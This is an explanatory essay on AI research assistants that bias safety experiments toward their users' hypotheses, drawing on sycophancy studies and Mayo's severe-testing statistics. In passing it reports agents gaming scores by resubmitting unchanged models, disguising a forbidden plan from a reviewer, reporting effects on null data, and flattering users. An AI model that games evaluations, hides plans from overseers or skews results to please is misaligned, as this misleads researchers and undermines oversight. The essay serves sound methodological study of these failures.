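# Keeping AI research assistants from confirming their users' hypotheses in safety research

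## What AI assistants do in safety research and how they can confirm a hypothesis

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how their developers can prevent it. Much of it is experimental. A researcher takes a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text), changes its training or instructions, and measures whether it then lies less or refuses dangerous requests more often. By late 2026, AI systems do a good part of this work. An assistant is any AI system that does part of a researcher's work, from fixing a line of code to running a whole project. An agent is an assistant that carries out many steps on its own.

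Researchers usually start with a hypothesis and tell the assistant what it is. If the assistant then searches, selects or writes in ways that favour the hypothesis, the researcher gets support that does not come from the data. This is assistant-driven confirmation, which is easy to miss because it requires no false statement or bad intent.

### The work that researchers hand over

The AI labs' main strategy for alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is to use AI to speed up safety research, according to frmsaul's post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026). The easiest tasks to delegate are those with a numerical score that anyone can check. In frmsaul's division of labour, humans choose which scores are worth raising and interpret surprising results.

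Projects divide the work between researchers and AI in various ways. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report using AI to help write their software, analyse their experimental agents' logs, and edit tables and figures. They verified the output at each phase. Agents did more of the work in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (October 2026), a machine-learning paper that is not about safety. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 models proposed and criticised experiment designs, wrote the experiment and analysis scripts, launched and monitored the runs, and drafted the analyses.

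Safety researchers also use one model to repair another. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol twelve hours to make a smaller model safer, starting from a version whose refusals had been removed. The agent wrote its own example conversations, trained the small model on them, and tested each attempt on 338 questions. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, graded every answer three times, and the score was the average. The agent could use a second set of 337 questions only after it had settled on a final version.

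In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this on a larger scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their Claude agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, wrote the code, trained a model for about half an hour, and submitted the result for scoring. It could see the scores when it repeated the process, which it did for up to 48 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour the team paid human researchers.

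### One request, step by step

A researcher might ask an AI assistant to "show that our training method reduces deception". People often write to colleagues this way, but the request assumes the result. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a study of AI agents as data analysts in social science, identifies this kind of wording as a risk because an agent's work may follow the instruction to seek supportive evidence rather than the data. The rest of the project involves a series of choices, any of which can bias the result towards confirming the hypothesis.

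1. The assistant reads earlier work. Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, in September 2026, point out that an agent can phrase its searches in the user's terms, rank supportive sources first, overlook literature with unfamiliar vocabulary, and sum up mixed evidence agreeably.
2. It settles what "deception" means. Chen and colleagues used a narrow definition: stating something the model privately knows to be false when under pressure. Misleading by omission falls outside it. A method might reduce outright lies and leave omissions alone, and then the definition decides the result.
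3. It writes the test prompts. Prompts that resemble the training examples will tend to show more improvement than unfamiliar ones.
4. It sets up the comparison. The new method may get a day of tuning while the old one gets a single run at default settings.
5. It debugs. After a disappointing result the assistant rereads the code for errors, and after a pleasing one it moves on, so the errors that help the hypothesis survive.
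6. It has another model score the answers, and someone must write that model's instructions. Whether an evasive reply counts as honest, and whether garbled replies drop out of the total, can move the score a long way.
7. It analyses the data, with a choice of measures, subsets and repeat runs, and a choice of when to stop.
8. It writes the report, where an unfavourable run can end up in an appendix or nowhere.

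The choice of which run to report matters even when every run is genuine. In the deception experiment, according to Anthropic's summary, Claude made more than 150 attempts on one small model and by the end had closed 82% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Chen and colleagues warn that a figure like this is biased upwards, because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. By a rough calculation, the highest of 150 scores would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average if all the methods were equally good and their scores were normally distributed around the true value. As a safeguard, the team also tested the leading method on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and it beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours, so the improvement is real, though the 82% figure probably overstates it.

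Their monitoring also flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those, the agent exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model to get another draw of the score. Agents have even reported significant findings on null data, which testers build to contain no real effect.

### Sycophancy and its sources

The most familiar reason to expect an assistant to lean towards confirming a user's hypothesis is sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of the experts, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count. Benchmark results also conflict, with Google's Gemini ranking as the most sycophantic model on one benchmark and the least on another. Of the 70 papers, 44 cover models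 giving up a correct answer to match a user's error. Only 16 cover models favouring the user's view through framing, selective evidence or the omission of alternatives, which is the form closest to the eight choices above.

The usual explanation is that developers train models on human approval. They show people pairs of answers and record which one each person prefers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. If people tend to like being agreed with, the language model learns to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put this mathematically. Take the answers a model gives before this training, and let *A* be 1 when an answer endorses the user's belief and 0 when it does not. To a first approximation, training pushes agreement up or down according to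 the sign of the covariance between *A* and the learned reward *r*. For a yes-or-no quantity this works out as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,r)=p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{disagree}})$$

where *p* is the share of answers that agree and the bars mark average rewards. Agreement therefore grows whenever agreeing answers earn more on average, even if the best single answer is a disagreement.

Something similar happened on 25 April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, "noticeably more sycophantic", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported that OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training signal, and that this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

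Training models on human approval probably does not explain all of their sycophancy, and recent measurements suggest it may not explain most of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from raw text and example conversations, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

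*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deferring to an answer the user suggests from dropping an answer when the user merely objects. Yao and colleagues put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions and measured how far it moved the model's probabilities. Every base model (one trained only on raw text) already deferred to such claims, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping an answer after an objection was largely absent from base models and appeared after the later training stages. Yang and colleagues saw base models abandon correct answers at rates of 59% to 78%, but their simulated users escalated to justifications and citations, while the objection in Yao and colleagues' study gave no reason.

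Deference to a claim in the prompt is the more worrying of the two behaviours for research. The request "Show that our method reduces deception" contains such a claim, and it comes from someone who presumably knows the subject. If base models already defer in this way, fixing preference training alone will not remove the problem. However, both teams tested small models on quizzes and conversations, which are very different from a research project.

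Users' checking habits may also push assistants toward agreement. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) analyse a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to a user who cannot tell how reliable it is. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, every optimal way of answering is sycophantic for some answers, even though the company gains nothing from agreement itself. The result is theoretical, but the habit it assumes is fairly common in laboratories, where people recheck their code after an unexpected result but put an expected one straight into the draft.

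### Confirmation bias and the number task

Even an assistant unaffected by its user's wishes could confirm the user's hypothesis by testing it badly. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and neglect evidence that would challenge it. The classic demonstration is *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960). Wason told 29 psychology students, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after each set Wason told them whether it fitted. They were to announce the rule only when they were highly confident.

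The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Six students got it right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. A typical first-year student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, heard "yes" every time, and announced that each number is two more than the last. Wason divided the number of sets that conflicted with the reasons a student had given by the number that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for students whose first announcement was right and 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong. The successful students also tried more sets of numbers before announcing a rule, 8 on average against fewer than 4. Three students were told that their rule was wrong and later announced the same rule in different words.

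Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, have since found that language models often play the game the same way.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that which tests can refute a hypothesis depends on how it relates to the truth, so a good investigator should not always test cases where the hypothesis predicts "no". They call a test of a case where it predicts "yes" a positive test. Wason's students relied on positive tests, which could not refute their guess because every set that goes up by two also fits the true rule, that the numbers go up. If the true rule had been narrower than the guess, say "consecutive even numbers", only a positive test, such as 1, 3, 5, could have refuted the guess.

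Positive tests are often the better bet as well. Let *p* be the share of all cases that have the property in question, and suppose the hypothesis picks out about the same share. Write *z*⁺ for the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis and *z*⁻ for the chance that a negative test does. Then

$$z^{+}\approx z^{-}\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If one case in ten has the property, a positive test is nine times as likely as a negative one to expose an error. Language models rarely tell serious lies in ordinary use, so it makes sense for someone with a theory about which prompts trigger them to try those prompts first.

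The deception request shows where this stops working. Suppose the training method has made the model vaguer about everything. The trained model will then lie less on every prompt that invites a lie, and the results from a thousand such prompts will all fit the hypothesis. Plain questions that give the model no reason to lie would reveal the problem, because the hypothesis predicts no change on them, yet the model's answers have become vaguer. If the method instead works only on some kinds of lie, plain questions won't reveal that, and the researcher needs a wider range of prompts that invite lies. Klayman and Ha advise testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, whether or not it predicts a change in those cases.

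### Agreement, invention and sabotage

Assistants can also damage research through hallucination and sabotage, which have little to do with confirmation. An assistant hallucinates when it makes something up, such as a benchmark score that no run produced. Invented facts can count against a hypothesis as easily as for it, and a reader can find them by checking the logs. Sabotage is when an AI system deliberately corrupts the work for its own ends. It might hide a safety method's failure even from a researcher who expected the method to fail.

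An assistant that agrees with its user's hypothesis can write a misleading report even when every number is correct and every run is real, because of what it chose to run and what it left out. Checking facts line by line will not catch this. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs, without assuming intent, because most studies cannot observe intent. This section covers only assistants that agree, though real cases can be hard to classify. Some of the agents that Chen and colleagues flagged had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer, which is much closer to deceit than running the same model twice.

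### Why safety research is exposed

These problems affect all experimental fields, but they are particularly bad in safety research because nobody can directly observe how a model would behave in every situation that matters. Researchers have to measure proxies instead. Chen and colleagues call their own evaluations "only proxies" for misbehaviour in real use. When there are many imperfect proxies for the same quantity, an assistant has many defensible ways to confirm the user's hypothesis.

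The direction of the error is also hard to predict. A company about to release a model would like to hear that it is safe. A team that studies dangerous behaviour may hope just as much to find some, because an alarming demonstration gets attention and can change policy. An assistant biased towards its user's expectations will skew results towards safety for the company and towards danger for the team, perhaps when testing the same model, so readers cannot correct for the bias by discounting every finding that a model is safe.

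An experimenter told Wason's students when they were wrong, and most of them eventually found the rule. But outside the laboratory, Wason wrote, "there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences". A researcher who accepts a false "yes" about deception may not learn of the error until the model is in use.

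## When a result counts as evidence: the severe-testing account

When nobody can confirm the answer, a safety researcher has to judge a result by how it was produced. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has spent three decades working out how to do that. In the version Mayo (2024) presented at a seminar, we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. By this standard, passing a thousand prompts that invite lies is poor evidence that a training method makes a model honest, because a model that had only become vaguer would pass them too.

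### Bad evidence, no test

Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, begins with a minimum requirement that she expects everyone to accept. If a method was practically certain to find agreement with a claim, whether or not the claim is true, the agreement is "bad evidence, no test". Her example is a model used in cancer trials at Duke University, for which more than 100 patients signed up. The model was supposed to predict which chemotherapy would work for each patient. The usual check on such a model is to hold back some data and see whether the model predicts them. According to a student whistleblower, the developers kept only the samples that fitted the model best and removed over half of the originals. When researchers at another centre kept the held-back data separate, the predictions were no better than chance. The developers' check could hardly have failed, so it did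 not really test the model. An assistant that discards "garbled" replies until the score improves does the same thing on a smaller scale.

The term "severity" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations support a theory only if they result from serious attempts to refute it. Popper also proposed a measure, which Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, sets out. For evidence *e*, hypothesis *h* and background knowledge *b*, severity is

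$$\frac{p(e\mid h,b)}{p(e\mid b)}$$

A test is severe in this sense when the hypothesis makes the evidence much more probable than background knowledge alone does. Popper added that the attempt to refute the hypothesis must be sincere. He did not mean sincerity as a state of mind, and he conceded that no formula could capture this requirement.

Mayo thinks Popper's account is incomplete. The ratio relates statements to one another, so it comes out the same whether the investigator ran one test or ran a hundred and reported the best. Her version measures the procedure that produced the evidence. Popper also thought that a hypothesis that survives testing has a good record so far, but that this doesn't justify relying on it. Mayo thinks it does, provided the method would very probably have caught an error if there were one.

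Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, give the definition as two conditions. A hypothesis *H* passes a severe test with data *x* if:

- *x* agrees with *H*; and
- if *H* were false, the test would very probably have given a result that fits *H* less well than *x* does.

Mayo and Spanos compare a severe test to a hard exam. A high score is good evidence that a student has mastered the material because a student who hadn't would be very unlikely to score so well. An examiner who trusts such scores will also rarely be wrong over the years, but Mayo and Spanos regard that as a side benefit. They want to use error rates to learn about the particular case.

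### A worked example

Suppose an assistant tests a training method meant to reduce deception. Before training, the model gives deceptive answers to 30% of 400 prompts. After training, it does so on 22% of another 400. The observed reduction, *d*, is 8 percentage points. A repeat of the experiment would give a somewhat different figure by chance, and the standard error measures how different:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times 0.70}{400}+\frac{0.22\times 0.78}{400}}\approx 0.031$$

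or about 3.1 points.

A conventional analysis starts from a null hypothesis, here that training did not reduce deception. The p-value is the probability of a reduction at least as large as the observed one if training had no effect. The observed reduction of eight points is 2.59 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. A researcher who announces an effect whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will be wrong in 5% of the cases where no effect exists. This mistake is called a type I error, and failing to detect a real effect is called a type II error. The chances of making these mistakes are error probabilities. Neither an error probability nor a p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although people often read p-values that way.

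Mayo and Spanos use the same ingredients to grade every claim that someone might draw from the result. Take the claim that the true reduction is greater than some amount *d*₁. Assume that it is exactly *d*₁, and work out how often the experiment would then show a reduction no larger than the observed one:

$$\mathrm{SEV}(\text{effect}>d_1)=P(D\le d;\ \text{true effect}=d_1)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-d_1}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)$$

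*D* is the reduction a run of the experiment would show, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Assuming a true effect of exactly *d*₁ is cautious, because any smaller effect would raise the severity.

Severity is about 0.995 for "some reduction", where *d*₁ is zero, 0.83 for "more than 5 points", and only 0.5 for "more than 8 points". The last value is 0.5 because a method that truly removed 8 points would show a smaller reduction half the time. An assistant that writes "our method cuts deception by at least 8 points" is therefore making a claim that the data barely test, even though it measured a reduction of 8 points.

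Severity is easy to confuse with power, which is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. The reviewer who covered *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* for The Bactra Review admits to having confused the two. A researcher can calculate power before collecting data, but severity depends on the result and the claim.

### The effect of unreported tries

Now suppose the assistant tried 12 variants of the method, each with its own two sets of 400 prompts, and reported only the best. The report looks exactly the same: 30% before, 22% after. But a less favourable result would now require all 12 variants to come in below 8 points. If none of them works, the probability of that is 0.995 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 0.94. For the best of 100 variants it is about 0.62. In general, with *k* independent tries,

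$$\mathrm{SEV}_k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-d_1}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^{k}$$

Claims about the size of the effect suffer much more:

| Claim | One variant | Best of 12 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some reduction | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| More than 3 points | 0.95 | 0.52 | below 0.01 |
| More than 5 points | 0.83 | 0.11 | below 0.001 |
| More than 8 points | 0.50 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

If every variant were useless, the best of 12 would still show a reduction of about 5 points on average, and the best of 100 would show nearly 8.

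These figures assume that the tries are independent and that all the variants have the same true effect. Variants that share one set of "before" answers, or that differ only in small edits, tend to score high or low together, so severity falls less. A team can retest the winner once on new prompts, much as Chen and colleagues did, and that retest has the full severity of a single test.

Mayo and Spanos write that severity is "an attribute of the test procedure as a whole". With an AI assistant, the procedure includes every variant it tried and left out of the report, even those the researcher doesn't know about. A reader who takes the report at face value and calculates a severity of 0.995 has not found the severity of the test that was actually run, because the calculation ignores the omitted variants.

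### What a high severity leaves open

Assistants make test prompts easy to produce, but very large samples cause a different problem. With 40,000 prompts on each side, a fall from 30% to 29.2% gives a severity of about 0.99 for the claim that there was some reduction, but only 0.27 for the claim that the reduction was more than 1 percentage point. A sensitive enough test will detect differences too small to matter, and describing them only as "significant" hides how small they are.

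Safety researchers often hope for the opposite finding, that a change did no harm. The severity of "the increase is at most *d*₁" is the probability that the experiment would have shown a larger increase than it did if the true increase were *d*₁. Suppose the rate of deceptive answers is 30% without a new feature and 31% with it, again with 400 prompts on each side. The difference is within chance variation, and an assistant may well write that the feature "does not increase deception". But the severity of "the increase is at most 2 points" is only 0.62. The data do rule out an increase of more than 7 points, with a severity of 0.97. Mayo and Spanos invent a Ms Rosy who makes the assistant's mistake, and her claim that a discrepancy is negligible has a severity of 0.16.

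A severity of 0.995 also applies only to the statistical claim, not to its explanation. Mayo and Spanos point out that a raised average level of lead in people's blood would not establish where the lead came from. The statistician Art Owen makes a similar point in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019), a collection of responses to Mayo's book. He writes that a small p-value makes pure chance untenable, but the real cause may not be the one the user has in mind. In the deception example, the 8 points might come from vagueness rather than honesty, so a severe test of honesty has to include the plain questions that would expose vagueness.

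The calculation also depends on a statistical model. The statistician Christian Hennig broadly accepts Mayo's account, but notes in the same collection that her error probabilities are only as trustworthy as the model behind them. Tests of the model would have to be severe too, and he expects the severity of most such tests to be hard to compute. This is a practical worry when an AI writes the prompts. If the assistant produced each set of 400 by writing 100 templates and making four near-copies of each, the set carries roughly as much information as 100 prompts. The standard error then doubles, and the severity of "some reduction" drops from 0.995 to 0.90 even without selection.

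### Rubin on preregistration

If unreported tries lower severity, an obvious remedy is preregistration: recording the hypothesis, the analysis and the decision rule before the results can be seen. The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends it on the ground that it lets other people judge how severe a test was. Rubin illustrates the idea with a researcher who preregisters three tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and reports only the one that comes out significant. The chance of at least one false positive is

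$$1-(1-0.05)^3\approx 0.14$$

so the minimum severity is 0.86 and not 0.95. Anyone who compares the plan with the report can see that two tests are missing.

Rubin accepts this reasoning for Mayo's kind of severity when the researcher follows the plan exactly, but argues that preregistration doesn't increase Popper's kind. Popper's ratio depends on the evidence, the hypothesis and background knowledge, all of which are public, and not on how the researcher came to choose them. For Popper, the safeguard against a biased researcher is other researchers with different biases, who are eager to criticise a rival's favourite theory. Rubin adds that a test of one hypothesis has its own error rate, and that tests of other hypotheses have no logical bearing on it.

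This is correct for a variant that someone picked beforehand. Each useless variant in the example has about a 0.5% chance of showing 8 points or more, regardless of the others' results. But if an assistant tries 100 useless variants and reports only the best one to the researcher, the chance that it shows at least 8 points is 38%. That is the relevant figure for anyone who sees only the winners. Popper's critics can't easily help either, since they have no reason to ask about 99 variants that the report doesn't mention. Mayo similarly complains that an account that ignores cherry-picking leaves the investigator, the person most likely to follow a pet theory, to guard against it.

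Rubin's other argument is against Mayo's own kind of severity. Suppose a researcher plans to use Student's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, but finds that the two groups vary by different amounts. Welch's version of the test handles this better, so the researcher sensibly switches. Over many imagined repetitions, however, the procedure now includes both tests, and other samples would have prompted other sensible changes. Nobody can count those changes, so nobody can calculate the error rate or the severity. Rubin cites surveys from five fields in which, on average, about three-quarters of preregistered studies deviated from their plans. Lakens has proposed that reviewers judge a deviation by looking at the other defensible analyses and their results. Rubin replies that this still ignores the changes that different samples would have prompted.

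The argument works well against a plan that allows any adjustment the researcher finds reasonable, but it is much weaker against one that lists the permitted adjustments and their triggers. Such a plan is itself one fixed procedure, and an assistant can write it as code. Rubin also goes too far in concluding that an adjustable plan gives a reader no more information about severity than having no plan. An unknown error rate may still be small. Switching between two closely related t-tests usually changes the result very little, while choosing among 100 variants changes it a lot, and even a loose plan can help a reader tell which of these happened.

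Mayo doesn't treat preregistration as either necessary or sufficient. She writes that fixing a hypothesis in advance does not rule out bias, and that the same data can sometimes both suggest a claim and test it stringently. The reason for a choice matters more. Rubin discusses a case from Mayo and Cox (2010) in which a researcher plans to analyse two quantities directly and then analyses their logarithms. The p-value needs correcting if the researcher tried both and kept the more significant result, but not if the logarithms fit the assumptions of the analysis better. Rubin asks what happens when both are true, because the answer then seems to depend on the researcher's private intentions. An agent that keeps a full log records how many analyses it ran and in what order, which a human researcher seldom does, though the log may not show why it preferred one analysis.

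### Whether local tests add up

The researcher wants to know whether the method makes models more honest in general, not just on 400 particular prompts. In *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, Roberts (2013) examines whether an account built on low error probabilities can cover high-level theories at all. Rubin describes a challenge on this point from the philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues. A theory that consists of many local claims is true only if all of them are, so it is less probable than any one of them. If ten independent claims each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.60. The more local tests a theory's claims pass, the less probable the theory would seem to become.

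Mayo argues that severity is not the probability of a claim, so it doesn't multiply in this way, and that enough piecemeal results can make a severe test of a larger theory possible. Rubin defends her in a paragraph of the preprint that he removed from the published article after a reviewer objected. He argues that if a theory has to pass every local test, each added test makes a false theory less likely to pass them all, so severity increases.

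That is right if the theory is wrong everywhere, but a theory can also be wrong in a single place. Suppose a method reduces outright lies of every kind but has no effect on misleading omissions. Nine tests on outright lies will correctly pass, and only a test on omissions can show that the general claim, that the method reduces deception of every kind, is false. If that test misses the failure 5% of the time, the general claim has a severity of about 0.95 at best, and the other nine tests don't raise it. If nobody runs the omissions test, the severity is close to zero. A broad claim is only as well tested as its least tested part, so a long list of passed tests from an assistant can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

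### The Bayesian objection

Bayesian statisticians reject error rates as a measure of evidence. They use probability to express how strongly someone should believe a hypothesis, starting from a prior probability and updating it on the data. They usually measure evidence with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. In *Error and Inference*, a review of a book edited by Mayo and Spanos, Robert (2011) says he does not see why a p-value would meet the severity requirement or, if it does, why a Bayes factor would not.

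In the deception example, the data are about 18 times more probable if the method removes 5 points than if it does nothing. Suppose that only one such variant in 20 works, and that those that work remove 5 points. The probability that this one works is then

$$\frac{18\times 1}{18\times 1+19}\approx 0.49$$

So "some reduction" has a severity of 0.995 and a probability of roughly one half. Severity measures how well a claim has been tested, not how probable it is, and Mayo embraces the difference. Physicists thought the Higgs boson probable, or even necessary, long before they regarded its existence as well tested in about 2012. But someone deciding whether to deploy the method has good reason to want the probability as well.

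Mayo also argues that Bayesians need the probability of the data under a "catchall", the hypothesis that something else is true, including explanations that nobody has thought of. Robert answers that her own definition has the same problem, because it requires the probability of the result "if *H* were false". He adds that a well-defined alternative should always be available, since a researcher who rejects a hypothesis needs another model to work with. Mayo and Spanos can reply that the hypotheses in a test of a single quantity cover every possible value, because the reduction is either greater than *d*₁ or it isn't. But someone still has to think of the vaguer-model explanation before any test can target it, so the problem Robert raises applies to both Bayesians and severe testers.

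Some of the responses that Gelman and colleagues collected deserve more weight than others. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers said that the only long-term hope for a vague concept like severity was to embed it in Bayesian statistics, but he also said he had not read the book. Robert complained that its examples have at most two unknown quantities, and wondered how severity would work in more complicated models. Daniel Lakeland, who works in mathematical modelling, argued that how often errors occur is only one of the things people care about, since some errors have far worse consequences than others. The psychologist Brian Haig was strongly supportive. Gelman, a Bayesian, agreed with Mayo that how often a method goes wrong is fundamental to statistics, but disagreed with her focus on p-values and type I errors.

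Owen saw no advantage in severity over a confidence interval, the range of values that a standard test would not reject. In the deception example, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is 2.9 points, where severity is also 0.95. Mayo and Spanos responded that an interval does not distinguish among the values inside it, although the data are poor evidence for many of them. An analyst can avoid this problem by reporting intervals at several confidence levels, so the dispute is mostly about presentation.

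The data scientist Corey Yanofsky found a more serious problem. He noticed that in Mayo's examples severity equals the probability that a Bayesian with a neutral prior would calculate, so he looked for a case where the two differ and found one in experiments that let the investigator check the data along the way and stop early. In one such design, severity can fail to settle on the true value even as the information grows without limit. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* reports a related result, that severity does not converge without a threshold that changes with sample size. Agents often decide for themselves when to stop, so the simple formula should not be trusted for an open-ended run.

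The two camps also disagree about what 11 unreported failures mean. Mayo holds that they change the test's error probabilities. A strict Bayesian holds that results that could have occurred but didn't are irrelevant, so a researcher who has all 12 results need not correct for having looked 12 times. But a Bayesian who analyses all the variants together will learn from the 11 failures that such variants seldom have much effect, and will lower the estimate for the successful one accordingly. One who sees only the successful variant, and thinks it was the only one tried, will be misled as badly as anyone else.

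### What a Bayesian would ask of an assistant

So even a Bayesian with no interest in error rates would want the assistant to report every variant. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (Gelman and Hennig, 2015) lists further good practices that apply directly. Analysts should justify their choices with outside information, leave a "paper trail" from that information to the conclusion, consider competing theories, and show how the answer changes under other reasonable assumptions.

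For the deception request, the assistant would first write down three rival hypotheses: the method reduces lying, it makes the model vaguer, or it does nothing. It would then estimate the probability of the results under each. Prompts that invite lies would give nearly the same results under the first two, so the Bayes factor between honesty and vagueness is close to 1, and the assistant should say that the experiment cannot distinguish them. Assessing severity leads to the same verdict, but only if someone thinks to check the claim about honesty separately from the claim about the 8 points.

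The assistant would also have to state a prior and its source, such as the share of earlier variants that held up when retested. With a prior of one in 20, the method has about an even chance of working, while with a prior of one in two the same data give it a 95% chance. An assistant that leans towards its user's hypothesis could get the answer the user wants by choosing a generous prior, and the result would still look rigorous. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, cite a theorem showing that supposedly neutral default priors tend to give high probability to some false hypotheses. They also criticise conventional tests for detecting only conflict between data and a hypothesis, with no way to express positive support. The researcher would do better to set the prior from past records before the assistant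 sees any results, and to ask for the conclusion under a sceptic's prior as well.

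## The view that assistants should be built to seek refutation

Writing down rival hypotheses does little good if the assistant then runs only tests that the user's preferred hypothesis would pass. One remedy is to build the assistant to look for results that would prove the hypothesis wrong. An agent makes hundreds of small decisions during a project, and the researcher never sees most of them. A habit of looking for refutations could affect all of these decisions, while a rule about the final report comes too late to affect any.

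Refutation also takes less effort than it used to. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that scientists always knew they should attack their own results, but under pressure to publish, one more check seldom seemed worth the time. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can produce the best attempts to refute it just as easily. They therefore want every claim made with an agent's help to come with a record of such an attempt.

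Developers can instruct an assistant to seek refutation, train it to, or give the job to a separate agent.

### Instructions that make a model test its guess

Jhaveri and colleagues tried the first approach on Wason's number task with 11 models, counting three Qwen models twice, with and without written-out reasoning. Each model received three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. For 45 turns, it then alternated between guessing the rule and proposing a new set of numbers to test. It received feedback on whether each set fitted, but not on its guesses. Every starting set fitted at least four different rules, so a first guess was usually wrong.

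In an example from the study, the starting set was 12, −36, −36, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. The model guessed that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tried 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, got "yes" both times, and kept its guess.

To measure this habit, the team had another model turn each guess into a short computer program and ran the program on the next set. A test was compatible with the guess if the program returned "yes" and incompatible if it returned "no". The score is the number of incompatible tests divided by the number of compatible ones, much like the ratio Wason calculated for his students. Under ordinary instructions, the 11 ratios ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model mostly ran tests that fit its own guess. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games.

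The team then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people:

- **Think-in-Opposites** tells the model to pick one feature of the example, build a set with the opposite feature, and test it. If the new set still fits, the feature probably doesn't matter. A model that has noticed two equal numbers would try a set in which they differ.
- **Dual-Goal** gives the model two rules to find. Sets that fit the hidden rule are called DAX and all others are called MED, and the model has to describe both. A set that conflicts with its DAX guess is now a positive test of its MED guess, so even a model that prefers positive tests will end up testing both sides.

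Among the six models that write out their reasoning before answering, average success rose from 42% to 56%. Among the other five, Think-in-Opposites raised success from 19% to 25%, while Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. Across all 11, the two prompts together raised success from 32% to 39%. Qwen3-32B without reasoning did worst, falling from 33% to 10% under Dual-Goal and never finding a rule after its first guess. Keeping track of two rules takes extra work, which a model that has to answer at once may be unable to do.

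Models with higher ratios solved more games, as the view predicts. But an incompatible test is useful only if it distinguishes between rules that are still possible, and in two other results success did not rise with the ratio. Switching on reasoning in the three Qwen models raised their success while their ratios fell, in one case from 0.50 to 0.14. When the team gave models a list of possible rules to choose from, Think-in-Opposites more than doubled Qwen3-14B's ratio, from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%.

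The choice of rules also favoured testing cases that don't fit the hypothesis. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's case for positive tests, and explain that they followed Wason because their target rules are generally broad. But a safety hypothesis can be broader than the truth, for example if it says a training method reduces lying in general when it reduces only some kinds of lie. An assistant that always tested cases outside the hypothesis would miss that error.

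Even so, Dual-Goal suggests a better way to word a request. Instead of "show that our training method reduces deception", the researcher could ask what distinguishes the prompts on which the method reduces deception from those on which it doesn't. The assistant couldn't complete that task without finding some failures.

### Training the habit into the model

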